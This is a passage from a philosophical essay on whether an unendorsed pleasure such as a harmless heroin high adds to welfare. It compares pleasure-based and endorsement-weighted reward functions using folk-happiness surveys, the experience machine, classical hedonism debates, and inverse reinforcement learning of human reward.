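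How a modeller combines people's answers therefore matters. Common judgement is what most people would say, and most people said the murderous nurse was as happy as the kind one. R_E will count her pleasure in full if it follows the majority, but it will reduce her score a little if it uses the average rating, because a minority objected strongly.

Kneer and Haybron also doubt that the minority were objecting to immorality as such. About 80% of participants gave the two nurses the same rating. Only about 60% did so for both versions of a janitor, who either helps disabled students or steals from students to buy alcohol, and 50% did so for both versions of an uncle, who either reads to his niece or rapes her. The janitor's crime is the mildest of the three, so if people were responding to immorality alone, his two versions should have received the same rating most often.

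Participants' written explanations suggest that they were responding to something else. They often described the uncle as sick or deluded, and some took the janitor's drinking as a sign that he was unhappy. One expert on happiness wrote that many drug addicts say they are happy but decide once sober that "they were fooling themselves at the time".

That comment is the closest thing to a judgment on heroin in these studies, and it could mean two things. If the addicts were wrong about how they felt, they had less pleasure than they claimed, and R_P should be lower. If they felt wonderful and later decided that the feeling wasn't worth having, R_P should stay the same and only R_E should fall.

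In the first study, Phillips and colleagues excluded participants who didn't accept that the characters felt good, rarely felt bad and were satisfied with their lives. This ruled out about half of those who read about the uncle. They may have believed that he felt good but not that he rarely felt bad, which would explain why ratings of "feels good" stayed so high in the later study.

Kneer and Haybron then wrote stories about wrongdoing that the character's own society accepted, since this is less likely to suggest a disturbed mind. Some of their 164 participants compared a cheerful slave-owner in the American South with an equally cheerful doctor. The rest compared a thirteenth-century warrior who tortured captives with a merciful trader. On average, participants rated the bad characters' happiness at nearly 6 out of 7, only 0.35 standard deviations below the good characters'. About four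 in five rated the two men the same. When asked what "happy" means, about four in five also said that it describes only a positive state of mind and doesn't also require being a good person.

An article from the Cognitive Science Society offers one way to reconcile the two sets of results. It reports that Americans see happiness as requiring inner harmony, but will call a bad person happy if they believe he is at peace with himself. It is hard to believe this of a child abuser, but easier to believe it of a slave-owner whose neighbours all approve of him. People would presumably not call Frankfurt's unwilling addict happy, because he is fighting his own desire for the drug, but they might call the willing addict happy.

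Kneer and Haybron's *The Folk Concept of the Good Life* used similar stories, plus one about a businessman whose work harms people in a distant country, and asked 283 participants more questions. The character's morality had a modest effect on whether participants said he "is happy" (0.36 standard deviations) or "is doing well" (0.43), and roughly three-quarters of them made no distinction between good and bad characters on either question. It had a much larger effect on whether they said he "leads a good life" (1.02). But the bad characters still averaged about the middle of the scale for a good life, so participants weren't using the phrase to mean just a morally good life.

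In an earlier study, Kneer and Haybron asked whether people think happiness and well-being depend only on a person's state of mind. The characters in the study did nothing wrong, but some had been deceived, for example about a betrayal. Judgements that someone was happy tended to depend only on the person's state of mind, while judgements that someone was doing well or had a good life also depended on facts outside it. The table combines the two findings.

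| Problem with the life | "Is happy" | "Is doing well" | "Leads a good life" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongdoing that the person's society accepts | Small effect | Small effect | Large effect |
| Deception the person doesn't know about | Little or no effect | Lowers the rating | Lowers the rating |

Of the three phrases, "doing well" is the closest in meaning to welfare. This evidence suggests that most people think a slave-owner can do well, but that a deceived husband is doing less well than he feels. If so, a modeller who wants R_E to represent people's views of welfare has more reason to discount pleasures based on false beliefs than to discount the pleasures of bad people.

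### The experience machine

The best-known thought experiment about pleasure extends deception to a whole life. Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, imagines a machine that can give a person any experience they want. They float in a tank with electrodes attached to their brain and believe they are writing a great novel or making a friend. Every two years they come out briefly to choose their next experiences. In a 1989 version, they enter for life. Other people can use the machine too, so nobody has to stay outside to look after others.

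Nozick expects most people to refuse to plug into the experience machine, and gives three reasons. People want to do things, not merely to have the experience of doing them. They want to be a certain kind of person, but someone who has spent years in the tank is neither brave nor cowardly. And they want contact with a reality that human beings didn't make.

The argument against hedonism about welfare can be set out in steps:

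1. If hedonism is true, only how pleasant or painful a person's experiences are can, in itself, make their life go better or worse.
2. A life in the machine could be more pleasant than any real life.
3. So if hedonism is true, a life in the machine could be better for a person than any real life.
4. The vast majority of reasonable people would refuse to enter the machine for life.
5. The best explanation is that reality matters to them for its own sake.
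6. If reality matters to them in this way, that is good evidence that it contributes to how well a life goes.
7. So hedonism is probably false.

The second step is true by stipulation, because Nozick can make the machine as pleasant as he likes. The fourth is a prediction about what people would choose and the fifth is a claim about why, so surveys can provide evidence about both. Weijers and Nicholls (2018) present objections to each in *Freebie Problem*.

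The sixth step is a philosophical claim. Nozick thinks people want contact with reality because it is important, so their refusal is a sign of its value and not what makes it good for them.

Nozick notes that some people regard psychoactive drugs as "mere local experience machines", while others see them as a way to reach a deeper reality. Few people would claim that heroin reveals a deeper reality, so it seems to belong with the machines. But Nozick's argument concerns a whole life spent plugged in, and he allows that a temporary visit could give pleasures that are "quite acceptable in limited doses". Someone could therefore refuse a lifetime in the machine and still fully endorse the pleasure of one evening on heroin.

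### Would people plug in?

Most people refuse to enter the experience machine when they read Nozick's own scenario. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013), Weijers reports that 66 of 79 first-year students (84%) chose reality. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* gives 71% for a study by Hindriks and Douven. It also reports that 9% of those who refused in Weijers's test said something like "getting out every two years would be depressing", which is a complaint about unpleasant experiences that a hedonist could also make.

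Another possible reason for refusing is status quo bias, an inappropriate preference for things to stay as they are. De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, tested this by reversing the scenario. He asked American students to imagine learning from a reliable source that they had been living in a machine all along and could now leave. If people value reality for its own sake, they should want to leave.

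When real life would be worse than life in the machine, only 3 of 24 participants chose reality. That version is a poor test of the fifth step, because someone can value reality and still prefer the machine to a worse real life. A neutral version is a better test. It warned participants that life outside would be nothing like the life they knew, without saying that it would be worse, and 59% chose to stay in the machine.

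Smith later got 71% with a similar scenario and a more varied group of people from two countries. He also pointed out that leaving the machine can mean losing everyone one knows, so a person might stay because they are attached to their friends rather than because they prefer whatever is familiar. His own experiments suggest that this attachment made status quo bias look stronger in de Brigard's results than it was, although Weijers thinks the bias still had some effect.

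Weijers tried to remove such influences one at a time. He first cut features of Nozick's story that were irrelevant to the question, which lowered the proportion choosing reality by 16 percentage points. It fell by another 12 points when participants judged what would be best for a stranger called Boris instead of for themselves. In the final version, Boris has already lived partly in the machine and partly in reality, so neither choice simply continues the life he has. This lowered the proportion by a further 12 points. Altogether it fell from 84% to about 44%, so a small majority favoured the machine.

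Weijers concludes that this version gives no strong evidence for or against hedonism. Nozick's argument needs the vast majority to choose reality, and they no longer do. But Boris's experiences are far more enjoyable in the machine, so if people cared only about how his life felt, nearly everyone should have sent him there. Hedonists still have to explain why more than two in five didn't.

People may weigh different things when advising a stranger than when choosing for themselves. According to *The experience machine and the expertise defense*, some people would refuse to enter the machine themselves but would tell a stranger to enter it permanently. Bias may distort their choice for themselves, or they may think less carefully about what would matter to the stranger besides enjoyment. The paper also presents evidence against the claim that professional philosophers are immune to these biases.

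The tank and electrodes may put people off as well. Hindriks and Douven compared the machine with two less disruptive offers, a pill that provides pleasant experiences and a pill that improves a person's overall functioning. This comparison is useful because heroin is much more like the first pill than like the tank. The second pill changes what people can do as well as how they feel, so someone could prefer it to the first for Nozick's reason that people want to do things, not just experience them.

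Defenders of Nozick's conclusion can also argue for it without asking people to choose between lives. Weijers and Nicholls describe an argument by the philosopher Eden Lin that compares two lives that feel exactly the same, one lived in reality and the other in a machine. If the real life is better for the person living it, then something besides experience affects welfare. Nobody has to give up a familiar life in this comparison, so status quo bias should affect people's answers much less. The finding that people think a deceived person is doing less well gives the argument some support, since they were judging someone else's life and had no choice to make.

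None of these results gives a modeller an endorsement score. Under the multiplying rule, someone who refuses a machine twice as pleasant as real life must endorse its pleasures less than half as much as real ones. But Weijers's scenarios describe life in the machine only as "vastly more enjoyable", so a modeller has no ratio to use. People might also refuse because they are attached to their friends or dislike the tank, and neither reason is a judgement about pleasure.

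### How far common judgement depends on wording and culture

In one happiness experiment after another, participants rated the bad character as less happy on average than the good one, whether they read one story or two, and whether or not they studied happiness for a living. The size of the difference varies widely, from about 1.6 standard deviations for the two Marias to about a third of one when the wrongdoing is socially accepted.

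People give different answers about the same person depending on whether they are asked if that person "feels good", "is happy" or "leads a good life". *The Folk Concept(s) of Happiness*, an informal set of surveys, suggests that "happy" mainly describes a state of mind, while "happy life" comes closer to well-being. Other changes in wording have surprisingly little effect. In an earlier test with a version of the Boris story, participants read that people in the machine still make their own decisions, and 60% of 124 wanted him connected. In the later test, participants read that people only feel as if they are deciding, and about 56% wanted him connected.

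These studies provide little evidence about differences between cultures. Most of the happiness studies used American participants, and Kneer and Haybron's 2023 experiment included only native English speakers. Phillips and colleagues deliberately set aside variation between languages and cultures, and *The Folk Concept of the Good Life* warns that its findings might hold only for speakers of American English. The linguist Anna Wierzbicka has argued that many languages may have no equivalent of "good life". Within Kneer and Haybron's sample, more religious participants were slightly less likely to distinguish between the good and bad characters, though one might expect the reverse if the moral view of happiness came mainly from religious people.

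The evidence about heroin is even thinner. Taking it need not involve cruelty or a false belief, so the cases of the poisoning nurse and the deceived husband are not close matches. To learn what people think of heroin's pleasure, a modeller would have to ask them about a dose with no after-effects, and ask separately whether the user feels good, is happy and is doing well. People could easily say that the user feels good but is not doing well. Whether they say the user is happy could depend on whether they picture someone content or someone fighting a craving.

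## Whether endorsement makes a pleasure better for the person

People may say that a heroin user feels good but isn't doing well. No survey can settle whether they would be right, because that is a question about welfare. If hedonism about welfare is true, R_P gives the correct value of every pleasure, and the high improves the user's life by as much as it pleases him. R_E gives the correct value only if endorsement makes a pleasure better for the person who has it.

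*Hedonism* (Heathwood, 2013) separates the hedonist claim that every pleasure is good in itself for the person who has it from the claim that nothing else is. R_P and R_E disagree mainly about the first claim. Someone who rejects the second because they think friendship and knowledge are also good in themselves can still count every pleasure in full. The experience machine is an objection to the second claim, so it doesn't directly support R_E. It suggests that reality matters as well as pleasure, but the machine's pleasures could still be worth as much as any others.

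### Reasons to count every pleasure

In *The Rationale of Reward*, Bentham wrote that push-pin, a children's game, is worth as much as music and poetry once people set prejudice aside. Mill misquoted him as saying that "quantity of pleasure being equal, push-pin is as good as poetry". The misquotation states R_P better than Bentham's own words do. Bentham also thought push-pin had some advantages over poetry, since anyone can play it and its pleasures are innocent, while few people enjoy poetry and poets deceive their readers.

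Bentham's reason for being a hedonist, which he shared with Epicurus and Mill, was a theory of motivation:

1. The only thing anyone desires for its own sake is their own pleasure.
2. Only what a person desires for its own sake is good in itself for them.
3. So only a person's own pleasure is good in itself for them.

Almost everyone now rejects this argument, including hedonists. People seem to want things other than pleasure for their own sake, such as their children's happiness or playing a piano part just right, and some want things to happen after they die. Heathwood points out that the second premise is also a problem for hedonists, because it makes a person's desires the basis of their welfare, which is a rival theory to hedonism.

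A more promising argument starts with someone who has friends, knowledge and achievements but enjoys none of them. It is hard to see how these things benefit a person who is utterly unimpressed by them. Hedonists infer that such things are good for people only because people usually enjoy them. But the example shows at most that nothing benefits a person unless they enjoy it. Defenders of R_E can accept this, because R_E also gives joyless friendships and achievements a score of zero.

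In 2022, Roger Crisp defended hedonism by arguing that few serious thinkers have denied that innocent pleasure is good, whereas philosophers have always disagreed about other goods, such as deep personal relationships. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism*, which quotes this argument, replies that the record may reflect the individualism of western culture and the fact that most of the philosophers were men, in societies that left relationships to women. Agreement about innocent pleasures is also no evidence about disputed ones, such as the pleasure of heroin.

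Nelson defends a form of hedonism in which only the intensity and duration of a pleasure affect its value, and he argues that this theory is simpler than its rivals. It is simpler than R_E, which needs an endorsement for each pleasure and a rule for applying it. But Nelson treats simplicity as a tiebreaker, so it supports hedonism only if hedonism does as well as other theories in every other respect.

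Other hedonists claim that we know directly that pleasure is good, much as we know what red looks like, and that we don't know the value of anything else this way. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith replied in 2022 that any such direct knowledge would only be of what pleasure feels like. How it feels is one more fact about the world, and we would still need a reason to think this fact makes pleasure good.

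### Whether heroin is bad only because of its effects

Hedonists have to say that getting high makes a person's life better in itself, just as eating chocolate or falling in love does. They can still advise against heroin, because other pleasures tend to last longer and do less damage. Ribbonfarm's essay *Body Pleasure* (2017) makes the same point, saying that only a very stupid pleasure maximiser would get addicted to heroin.

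This explains why people disapprove of ordinary heroin, but not why anyone would disapprove of a version with no after-effects. Hedonists can answer that people often mistake a reliable means for something valuable in itself. If we get pleasure every time we look at great art, we may come to think that looking at it is good even without the pleasure. Similarly, people who know that heroin reliably ruins lives could come to think that its pleasure is bad even without the harm, and so distrust a harmless dose too.

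Fanciullo (2020), in *Reviving Hedonism*, builds a related idea into a theory he calls reliabilist hedonism. He holds that welfare consists of enjoyable experience, and that people's intuitions about what is good for them track what has reliably led to enjoyment in the past. This could explain why someone who has been addicted to heroin has a low opinion of the high. It explains less well why the many people who have never taken heroin, and know about it only from others, share that opinion.

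The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks what evidence there is that people come to value things such as friendship and achievement because these things produce pleasure. It also notes that the argument could be reversed, since perhaps people overrate pleasure because it often leads to achievement and friendship. Without evidence about where these beliefs come from, the hedonist's explanation shows only that a low opinion of harmless heroin might be a mistake.

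### Disapproval as prejudice

In Bentham's day, English law punished sex between men by hanging. In *Offences Against One's Self* (1978), an essay he wrote around 1785 and never published, he looked for a reason to punish these men and found none. He argued that if both partners are willing, the act causes no pain to anyone and gives pleasure to both. He called the taste "perverted" and "miserable", but he didn't think his disapproval affected whether the men felt pleasure.

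Bentham compared them to a man who loves carrion. The taste is extraordinary, but it does no harm to someone who can eat fresh meat instead. The carrion disgusts only the person thinking about it, not the person eating it. Bentham thought people pass too easily from physical disgust to moral condemnation. He thought they do this especially when the disgusting act is also very pleasant, because pride sets them against their own pleasures and envy against other people's.

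He also proposes a test of what really motivates the critics. Great pleasures can lead to greater pains, and if that were the critics' objection, they would condemn each pleasure in proportion to the chance of such pains. They don't, and he concludes that "it is not the pain that angers them but the pleasure". Much of the disapproval of heroin passes this test, because terrible pains are quite likely to follow. Any disapproval that remains when people consider a dose they know to be harmless does not pass.

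Carlsmith similarly objects to "casual scorn" for pleasure. Some utilitarians hope for "hedonium", the best possible pleasure, and their critics picture a lab rat twitching on a heroin drip. Carlsmith replies that anyone who could feel such pleasure would find it sublime, full of energy, laughter and love. The rat image shows how a pleasure might look to an observer, whose distaste is poor evidence of how it feels.

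It doesn't follow that only the feeling matters, and Carlsmith says he isn't a hedonist. He imagines Phoebe, a physicist with a loving family, who has publicly refused to enter an experience machine. Her neighbour Allan has become convinced that only pleasure and pain matter, so he drugs her and puts her in one anyway. She now has more pleasure and less pain, but her family is fake and her physics is wrong. Wendell, another neighbour, thinks Allan has done something terrible.

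Carlsmith describes this reaction as a direct response to Phoebe's refusal, without first considering whether her life has become worse. One could therefore share Wendell's outrage and still think that each of her pleasures in the machine counts fully towards her welfare. The case is a strong objection to the view that only pleasure matters morally, but a much weaker one to using R_P as a measure of what is good for her.

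### When the majority is wrong

Bentham's essay raises a particular problem for a version of R_E that relies on common judgement. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two men spent a night together in London in 1785, that it gave each of them 8 units of pleasure, and that the community endorsed such pleasures at 0.05. R_E would score the night at 0.4 for each man. If two men had a night that felt exactly the same in London today, and the community endorsed it at 0.8, the score would be 6.4. It is very hard to believe that the second night is sixteen times as good for the men involved.

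Fear of the gallows may have made the first night less pleasant, and Bentham noted that public hatred is itself a severe punishment, which becomes more severe as more people share it. But R_P already subtracts the fear and shame as unpleasant experiences, so there is no further reason to discount the pleasure the men still felt.

R_E would also make the men's welfare change in an odd way. If a few thousand strangers changed their minds about sex between men, the value of the men's pleasure would rise, even if the men never heard about it and nobody treated them differently. Some philosophers hold that nothing can make a person better off unless it affects their experience, which rules out such changes. Others think that a betrayal can harm someone who never discovers it. But a betrayal, unlike a change in strangers' opinions, is part of the victim's own life.

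A defender of R_E could treat common judgement as evidence of which pleasures are worth having, rather than as what makes them worth having. The majority in 1785 would then have been mistaken. This position is more sensible, but the modeller then has to ask how reliable the majority is, and it is probably least reliable about pleasures that most people don't share and find disgusting.

Or the defender could count only opinions that survive an honest look at the facts. Bentham hoped that antipathy founded on prejudice would fade once people saw how little supported it. But the opinions that remained would no longer be current common judgement. Bentham also warned that if a majority's dislike were enough to justify punishment, one would never know where to stop. Similarly, if dislike were enough to reduce a pleasure's worth, a planner adding up everyone's welfare would have a reason to neglect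 the least popular minority.

### Swine, drunkards and murderers

The oldest complaint about hedonism is that it is a doctrine fit for pigs:

1. If only the amount of pleasure matters, a life of nothing but eating, sleeping and wallowing would be the best life for a human being, provided it were pleasant enough.
2. That would not be the best life for a human being, however pleasant it was.
3. So the amount of pleasure isn't all that matters.

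Plato had already made a similar complaint in the *Philebus*. Someone who had pleasure but no memory, foresight or thought wouldn't know they were enjoying themselves, and Socrates says they would live the life of an oyster. Hedonists can reply that people who remember their pleasures and look forward to new ones usually get far more pleasure than an oyster could. This helps with most real lives but doesn't address the first premise, which allows the pig as much pleasure as the argument needs.

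In an example closer to heroin, Moore compared a drunkard who is intensely pleased to be breaking crockery with a man who fully appreciates *King Lear*, and doubted that the drunkard's state of mind could be as good. Other critics cite malicious pleasures, such as those of the serial killer Ted Bundy. Many people think Bundy's enjoyment made his crimes worse.

Heathwood suggests that these critics may be making the wrong kind of judgement. Bundy's pleasure could be wicked, and could make the world worse, while still being good for Bundy. This would help explain why the pleasure is so offensive, since he did something horrible and benefited from it. The philosopher W. D. Ross asked people to compare a world where the virtuous are happy and the vicious miserable with a world where the reverse is true. Most people prefer the first, but they are judging the two worlds, not what is good for the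 vicious.

This reply is convincing for malicious pleasures, and it fits the finding that most people think a contented slave-owner can be doing well. It is less convincing when the pleasure harms the person who has it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it is awkward to say that a self-destructive pleasure is good for the person but bad in some other way. For heroin, hedonists must return to their earlier explanation that the pleasure is good for the user but its effects are bad for him.

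The drunkard is harder to judge. If he breaks only his own plates and has no regrets the next day, a hedonist will say his evening was undignified but as good for him as it was pleasant. People who still feel that a night at *King Lear* would have been better for him, even if he enjoyed it no more, have a reason to prefer R_E.

### Whether Mill is still a hedonist

Mill tried to answer the complaint about pigs without giving up hedonism. He claimed that an intellectual pleasure is worth more in itself than a bodily pleasure of equal intensity and duration. Moore and others objected that this isn't consistent with hedonism, and their objection takes the form of a dilemma:

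1. Either the higher quality of a pleasure makes it more pleasant, or it doesn't.
2. If it does, then quality is just more quantity, and Mill hasn't added anything to Bentham.
3. If it doesn't, then something other than pleasantness makes the pleasure better, and hedonism is false.

Crisp and Kringelbach read Mill as accepting the second step, since they take him to mean that higher pleasures are more pleasant. Poetry is then better for someone than push-pin only if they find it more pleasant, and for some people push-pin will be better.

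The third step depends on what counts as hedonism. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism* says the distinctive claim is that only pleasure and pain are of ultimate importance. Feldman argues that a theory like Mill's still qualifies because it calls only pleasures good in themselves. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Pleasure and the Good Life*, a review of Feldman's book, objects that he avoids the problem only by how he defines hedonism. The guiding idea of hedonism is that a life gets better only by containing more pleasure or less pain, and Feldman concedes that his theories rely on standards that have nothing to do with pleasure.

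Both sides of the dispute over whether Mill is a hedonist are partly right. He is a hedonist in holding that only pleasures are good, but he departs from hedonism in holding that a pleasure's value depends partly on something besides its pleasantness. R_E likewise assigns value only to pleasures, but how much it assigns depends partly on endorsement.

R_E might still be the right measure of welfare even if it isn't a form of hedonism. But its defenders need to explain why an opera's worth makes it better for someone who enjoys it while doing nothing for someone who is bored. The best answer is probably that a worthwhile thing can't benefit someone who doesn't respond to it. On this view, enjoyment allows a person to benefit from the opera, and the opera's worth helps determine how much.

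### Adjusting pleasure for truth or desert

Feldman has developed several theories of this kind, based on his view that pleasure is an attitude directed at something. One version adjusts the value of the pleasure according to whether what the person is pleased about is true. Another adjusts it according to whether the thing deserves to have someone take pleasure in it.

The singer whose manager pays the audience to clap is pleased because he falsely believes people love his singing, so the first version lowers the value of his pleasure. But a heroin user who is pleased to be feeling warm and peaceful really is feeling that way, so his pleasure seems to count in full. A truth adjustment therefore can't rank the feast above the heroin unless the user is mistaken about something else that pleases him.

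Adjusting the value of a pleasure for how much its object deserves it could rank a drugged pleasure below the pleasure of good food and company, if the drugged feeling deserves less pleasure. This resembles R_E, except that what a thing deserves needn't depend on what anyone thinks of it. The majority in 1785 could have been wrong about whether sex between men was a proper object of pleasure, so the theory avoids the absurd result that their disapproval lowered the men's welfare. But a modeller can't measure desert directly and would have to rely on somebody's opinion of it, which may be prejudiced too.

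Fanciullo sets out a similar theory, objective hedonism, on which the worth of what people enjoy partly determines how much the enjoyment adds to their welfare. He prefers reliabilist hedonism, because he thinks only this theory is entirely faithful to the principle that enjoyment is the good.

### Pleasures that a person rejects

A different defence of R_E relies on the person's own judgement. Railton held that whatever is good in itself for someone must be something they would find at least somewhat compelling or attractive, if they were rational and aware. To think otherwise would be to accept what he calls an "intolerably alienated" idea of a person's good. Hedonists use this requirement against friendships and achievements that a person doesn't enjoy, but one could also turn it against some pleasures:

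1. Nothing is good in itself for a person if it leaves them cold.
2. A pleasure that a person rejects on reflection leaves them cold in the way that matters.
3. So such a pleasure isn't good in itself for them.

The second premise is doubtful. Heathwood notes that if pleasure is an attitude of liking, then enjoying something is already a way of responding to it, so no one can be entirely indifferent to a pleasure. The argument is stronger if pleasure is only a feeling, because we can then imagine a creature that has the feeling and doesn't care about it at all. Human addicts are rarely like that. An unwilling addict who finds the high wonderful but is ashamed of it has mixed feelings, which is enough to meet Railton's requirement that people find a good attractive to some degree.

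The philosopher L. W. Sumner offers a more demanding theory, which Raibley (2013), in *Values, Agency, and Welfare*, classes as a form of life-satisfactionism. On this theory, a person's life is going well if they judge it satisfactory and feel satisfied with it. The satisfaction must also be informed and autonomous, meaning that the person would still be satisfied if they knew the relevant facts, and that their satisfaction reflects their own standards rather than ones someone else drilled into them.

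A heroin user who understood the risks, chose his way of life freely and is content with it could be doing well by this standard. His contentment would count for less if he were content only because he didn't know his supply was about to run out, or because the drug had left him unable to care about anything else. Sumner's conditions can be used to decide whose endorsement to trust, but not to score each pleasure. Someone could endorse every pleasure they have and still be dissatisfied with their life because their career has failed.

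Raibley reviews several problems with theories like Sumner's. A person who is very hard to please may be dissatisfied with a life full of pleasure, friendship and achievement, and it seems wrong to say that their life is going badly for that reason alone. Someone who never assesses their life would apparently have no level of welfare. People's answers also change with the wording of the question and with whom they compare themselves. R_E has versions of all these problems when it relies on the person's own verdict, since some people are hard to impress and others never think about whether their pleasures are worth having.

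### People trained to approve of little

People can also become more satisfied with life by lowering their standards, and others can lower those standards for them. For example, parents might teach their son that he deserves to enjoy himself and their daughter that her own enjoyment is selfish. Each child gets 5 units of pleasure from a holiday, but the son endorses his at 0.9 and the daughter endorses hers at 0.1, so R_E is 4.5 for him and 0.5 for her. If the family can afford to send only one of them, sending the son maximizes R_E, and the parents' unfair teaching becomes a reason to keep treating the daughter unfairly.

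R_E gives an even stranger result when someone is ashamed of a harmless pleasure. Suppose the woman who grew up believing that dancing is sinful gets 5 units of pleasure from a dance, endorses that pleasure at 0.2, and feels 2 units of shame. R_P scores the dance at 5 − 2 = 3, which implies that it was good for her on balance. R_E scores it at 0.2 × 5 − 2 = −1, which implies that she would have been better off staying at home. Under R_E, her upbringing lowers the score twice, by making her ashamed and by reducing the weight given to her pleasure.

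Sumner's requirement of autonomy is meant for such cases. If the sister's low opinion of her own pleasure isn't really hers, a modeller should ignore it, but what should replace it isn't obvious. The modeller could ask what she would think if she had grown up differently, but she could have grown up in many ways, all of which involve picking up standards from other people. The modeller could also ask whether she still holds the opinion after learning how she came by it, but thorough training might make her say yes. The simplest solution is to count her pleasure in full when her judgement isn't autonomous, which means using R_P for the people whose endorsement is most in doubt.

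R_P has its own difficulty with adaptation, because deprivation can change what people enjoy as well as what they approve of. A prisoner may learn to take intense delight in a patch of sunlight or an extra slice of bread. R_P counts this delight in full, and could in principle score him above a free man who is bored with his comforts. Hedonists can defend this result by saying that the prisoner really is enjoying himself, and would presumably enjoy much more if he were released. But someone who thinks he is badly off however much he enjoys the bread will need another theory. R_E won't help, because the prisoner may endorse his pleasures wholeheartedly.

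A theory based on what people value might do better. It holds that it is good for people to realise the goals, relationships and ideals that they identify with and care about for their own sake. Raibley suggests that changing what one really cares about is harder than lowering one's standards, so there are fewer shortcuts to welfare. But he also sees that a theory based only on reflective values could leave out ordinary desires and needs that a person doesn't endorse. He therefore requires people's values to fit with their fixed drives and emotional responses. The dancer's values conflict with her delight in dancing. On this view, that conflict is itself a problem for her welfare, and her disapproval doesn't automatically override her delight.

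### Counting for less or for nothing

Even if endorsement matters, an unendorsed pleasure could still be worth something. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one response to the objections to hedonism is that pleasure has value only under certain conditions, such as coming from an appropriate activity or relationship. Another is that every pleasure has a little value but must meet further conditions to have a lot. Fanciullo likewise points out that, in a theory of welfare, a second factor can affect how much something contributes to welfare without being required for it to contribute at all.

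The dancer might spend two evenings that are equally shameful to her, one dancing with delight she doesn't endorse at all and the other dancing with no pleasure. The first evening seems better for her, but it couldn't be if unendorsed pleasure counted for nothing. An infant's pleasure in a warm bath is an even clearer case, since the infant can't endorse it and it is surely good for the infant anyway.

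It is harder to test whether endorsement adds anything. We would have to imagine two people who feel exactly the same pleasure, with no shame, regret or pride. One calmly judges that the pleasure is worth having, and the other calmly judges that it isn't. Hedonists will say the two are equally well off, and that anyone who disagrees is probably imagining that the second person feels a little uncomfortable. This suspicion is reasonable, but people who accept Railton's requirement may still think the first person benefits more from the pleasure.

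A modeller who wants a position between R_P and the multiplying rule can let every pleasure keep some fraction, k, of its value and make the rest depend on endorsement:

value = p × (k + (1 − k) × e)

If k is 0, this is the multiplying rule, and if k is 1, it is R_P. The heroin dose gives 9 units of pleasure with an endorsement of 0.1, and the feast gives 6 with an endorsement of 0.9. With k at 0.5, the heroin is worth 4.95 and the feast 5.7, so the feast still ranks first. The dancer's evening is worth 3 − 2 = 1, so she should go. The heroin and the feast tie at 5.76 when k is 0.6. Anyone who thinks a pleasure keeps more than 60% of its value without endorsement should therefore accept R_P's ranking, on which this dose, considered apart from its effects, is better for the user than the feast.

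## What choices can reveal about a person's reward

Suppose a man takes heroin whenever someone offers it, even when he could have a feast instead. To conclude that R_P fits him and R_E doesn't, we have to assume that he has a reward function and that we know how his choices follow from it.

### Whether people have one reward function

In *AI Alignment and Human Reward*, the philosopher Patrick Butlin asks whether machines should try to learn people's reward functions. He uses the term for a person's innate disposition to treat some stimuli as good or bad when learning. Food and some kinds of company would have positive values, and injury would have a negative one. Ice cream and particular friends wouldn't be included, because people have to learn to value them.

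Butlin sees some promise in this. A life high in reward would probably contain good food, real friendships and little physical suffering. If making progress in learning is also rewarding, as some researchers think, such a life would contain knowledge and skill too.

But he also gives reasons for doubt. In standard reinforcement learning, the environment gives the agent its reward, much as a game gives a player points. A person's brain has to produce the reward signal itself, after inferring from what it perceives how rewarding a situation is. So the "agent" that receives the signal is only a part of the person, and direct brain stimulation could give that part a high-reward life while the person did nothing worthwhile.

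The brain also seems to have several systems for learning what things are worth. If they use different reward functions, no one has just one. One system might treat heroin roughly as R_P does and another roughly as R_E does, and there would be no fact about which function was really the man's. Reinforcement learning may also be a poor model of how people learn and choose, in which case people may have no reward functions.

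Part of the trouble, de Font-Reaulx argues in *Evidentialism about Reward* (2026), is that people expect reward to be both a simple signal that teaches the brain what to pursue and the thing a person ultimately wants. Innate signals from food, sex and injury could teach the brain. But if they were also the goal, science and love would only be ways of getting more signal, and the best life would consist of pressing a button that produced it. Acquired goals, such as proving a theorem or seeing one's children flourish, are more plausible as ultimate goals. But people have to learn them, and it is hard to see how they could do that without already having something to aim at.

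He solves this by separating the two jobs. Reward signals are evidence about a hidden quantity, which he calls basic value, and the mind tries to get as much of that quantity as it can. He compares this with vision, where the mind uses light on the retina as evidence, but what it estimates is an object's distance, not the light. An artificially produced reward signal is like an optical illusion, and people can discount it once they know where it comes from.

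On this view, a heroin user who thinks "that's only the drug" may be correcting a mistaken estimate. Basic value resembles R_E here, but it is defined by its role in the mind and needn't match what anyone approves of. For some people it might be pleasure, in which case the signal from heroin might not be misleading. People may also fail to correct a misleading signal. In one of de Font-Reaulx's examples, basic value depends on healthy eating but the signal responds to sugar, so the learner never learns the right values.

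A reader's comment on *Reward is the evidence from which we learn about our values* describes a sadist who feels good whenever he hurts someone, but doesn't endorse hurting people and so avoids it. It seems to the reader that his refusal shows what he values. R_E would easily explain his restraint. But if we knew only that he never hurt anyone, R_P and a fear of prison would explain it just as well.

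### From behaviour to reward

Economists and computer scientists have separately developed methods for working out people's rewards from what they do. Computer scientists call theirs inverse reinforcement learning. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that both fields assume people make choices that maximise expected reward over time, with some random variation. The researcher then looks for the reward function that best explains those choices.

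Inferring a person's reward from their choices can work well. In one study, researchers used 110 million trips from Google Maps to estimate how travellers weigh time, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and the resulting recommendations improved a measure of route quality by 16–24%. Few drivers are ashamed of the route they want, so it is fairly safe to assume they choose what they prefer.

Even when people are perfectly rational, their behaviour leaves some of their rewards undetermined. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that one can add

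Φ(s) − β E[Φ(s′)]

to the reward without changing what a rational person does. Here Φ is any score attached to situations, s is the present situation, s′ is the next one, E means the expected value, and β is the discount on the future.

Suppose a man walks to his dealer, where he can inject or walk home without injecting. We could score the walk there at 0, the injection at 9 and walking home without injecting at 0. We could also score them at 3, 6 and −3. Without discounting, the round trip totals 9 if he injects and 0 if he doesn't under both scorings, so his choices can't show whether he enjoys the walk there.

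Despite this gap, we could choose between R_P and R_E if we knew that the man was rational and had only the two evenings to consider. R_P gives the heroin 9 and the feast 6, as in the earlier examples, while R_E gives them 0.9 and 5.4. He would take the heroin if his reward were R_P and the feast if it were R_E, so we could tell which it was from one choice. But people who take heroin are often not doing what they think best.

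### Three accounts of the same man

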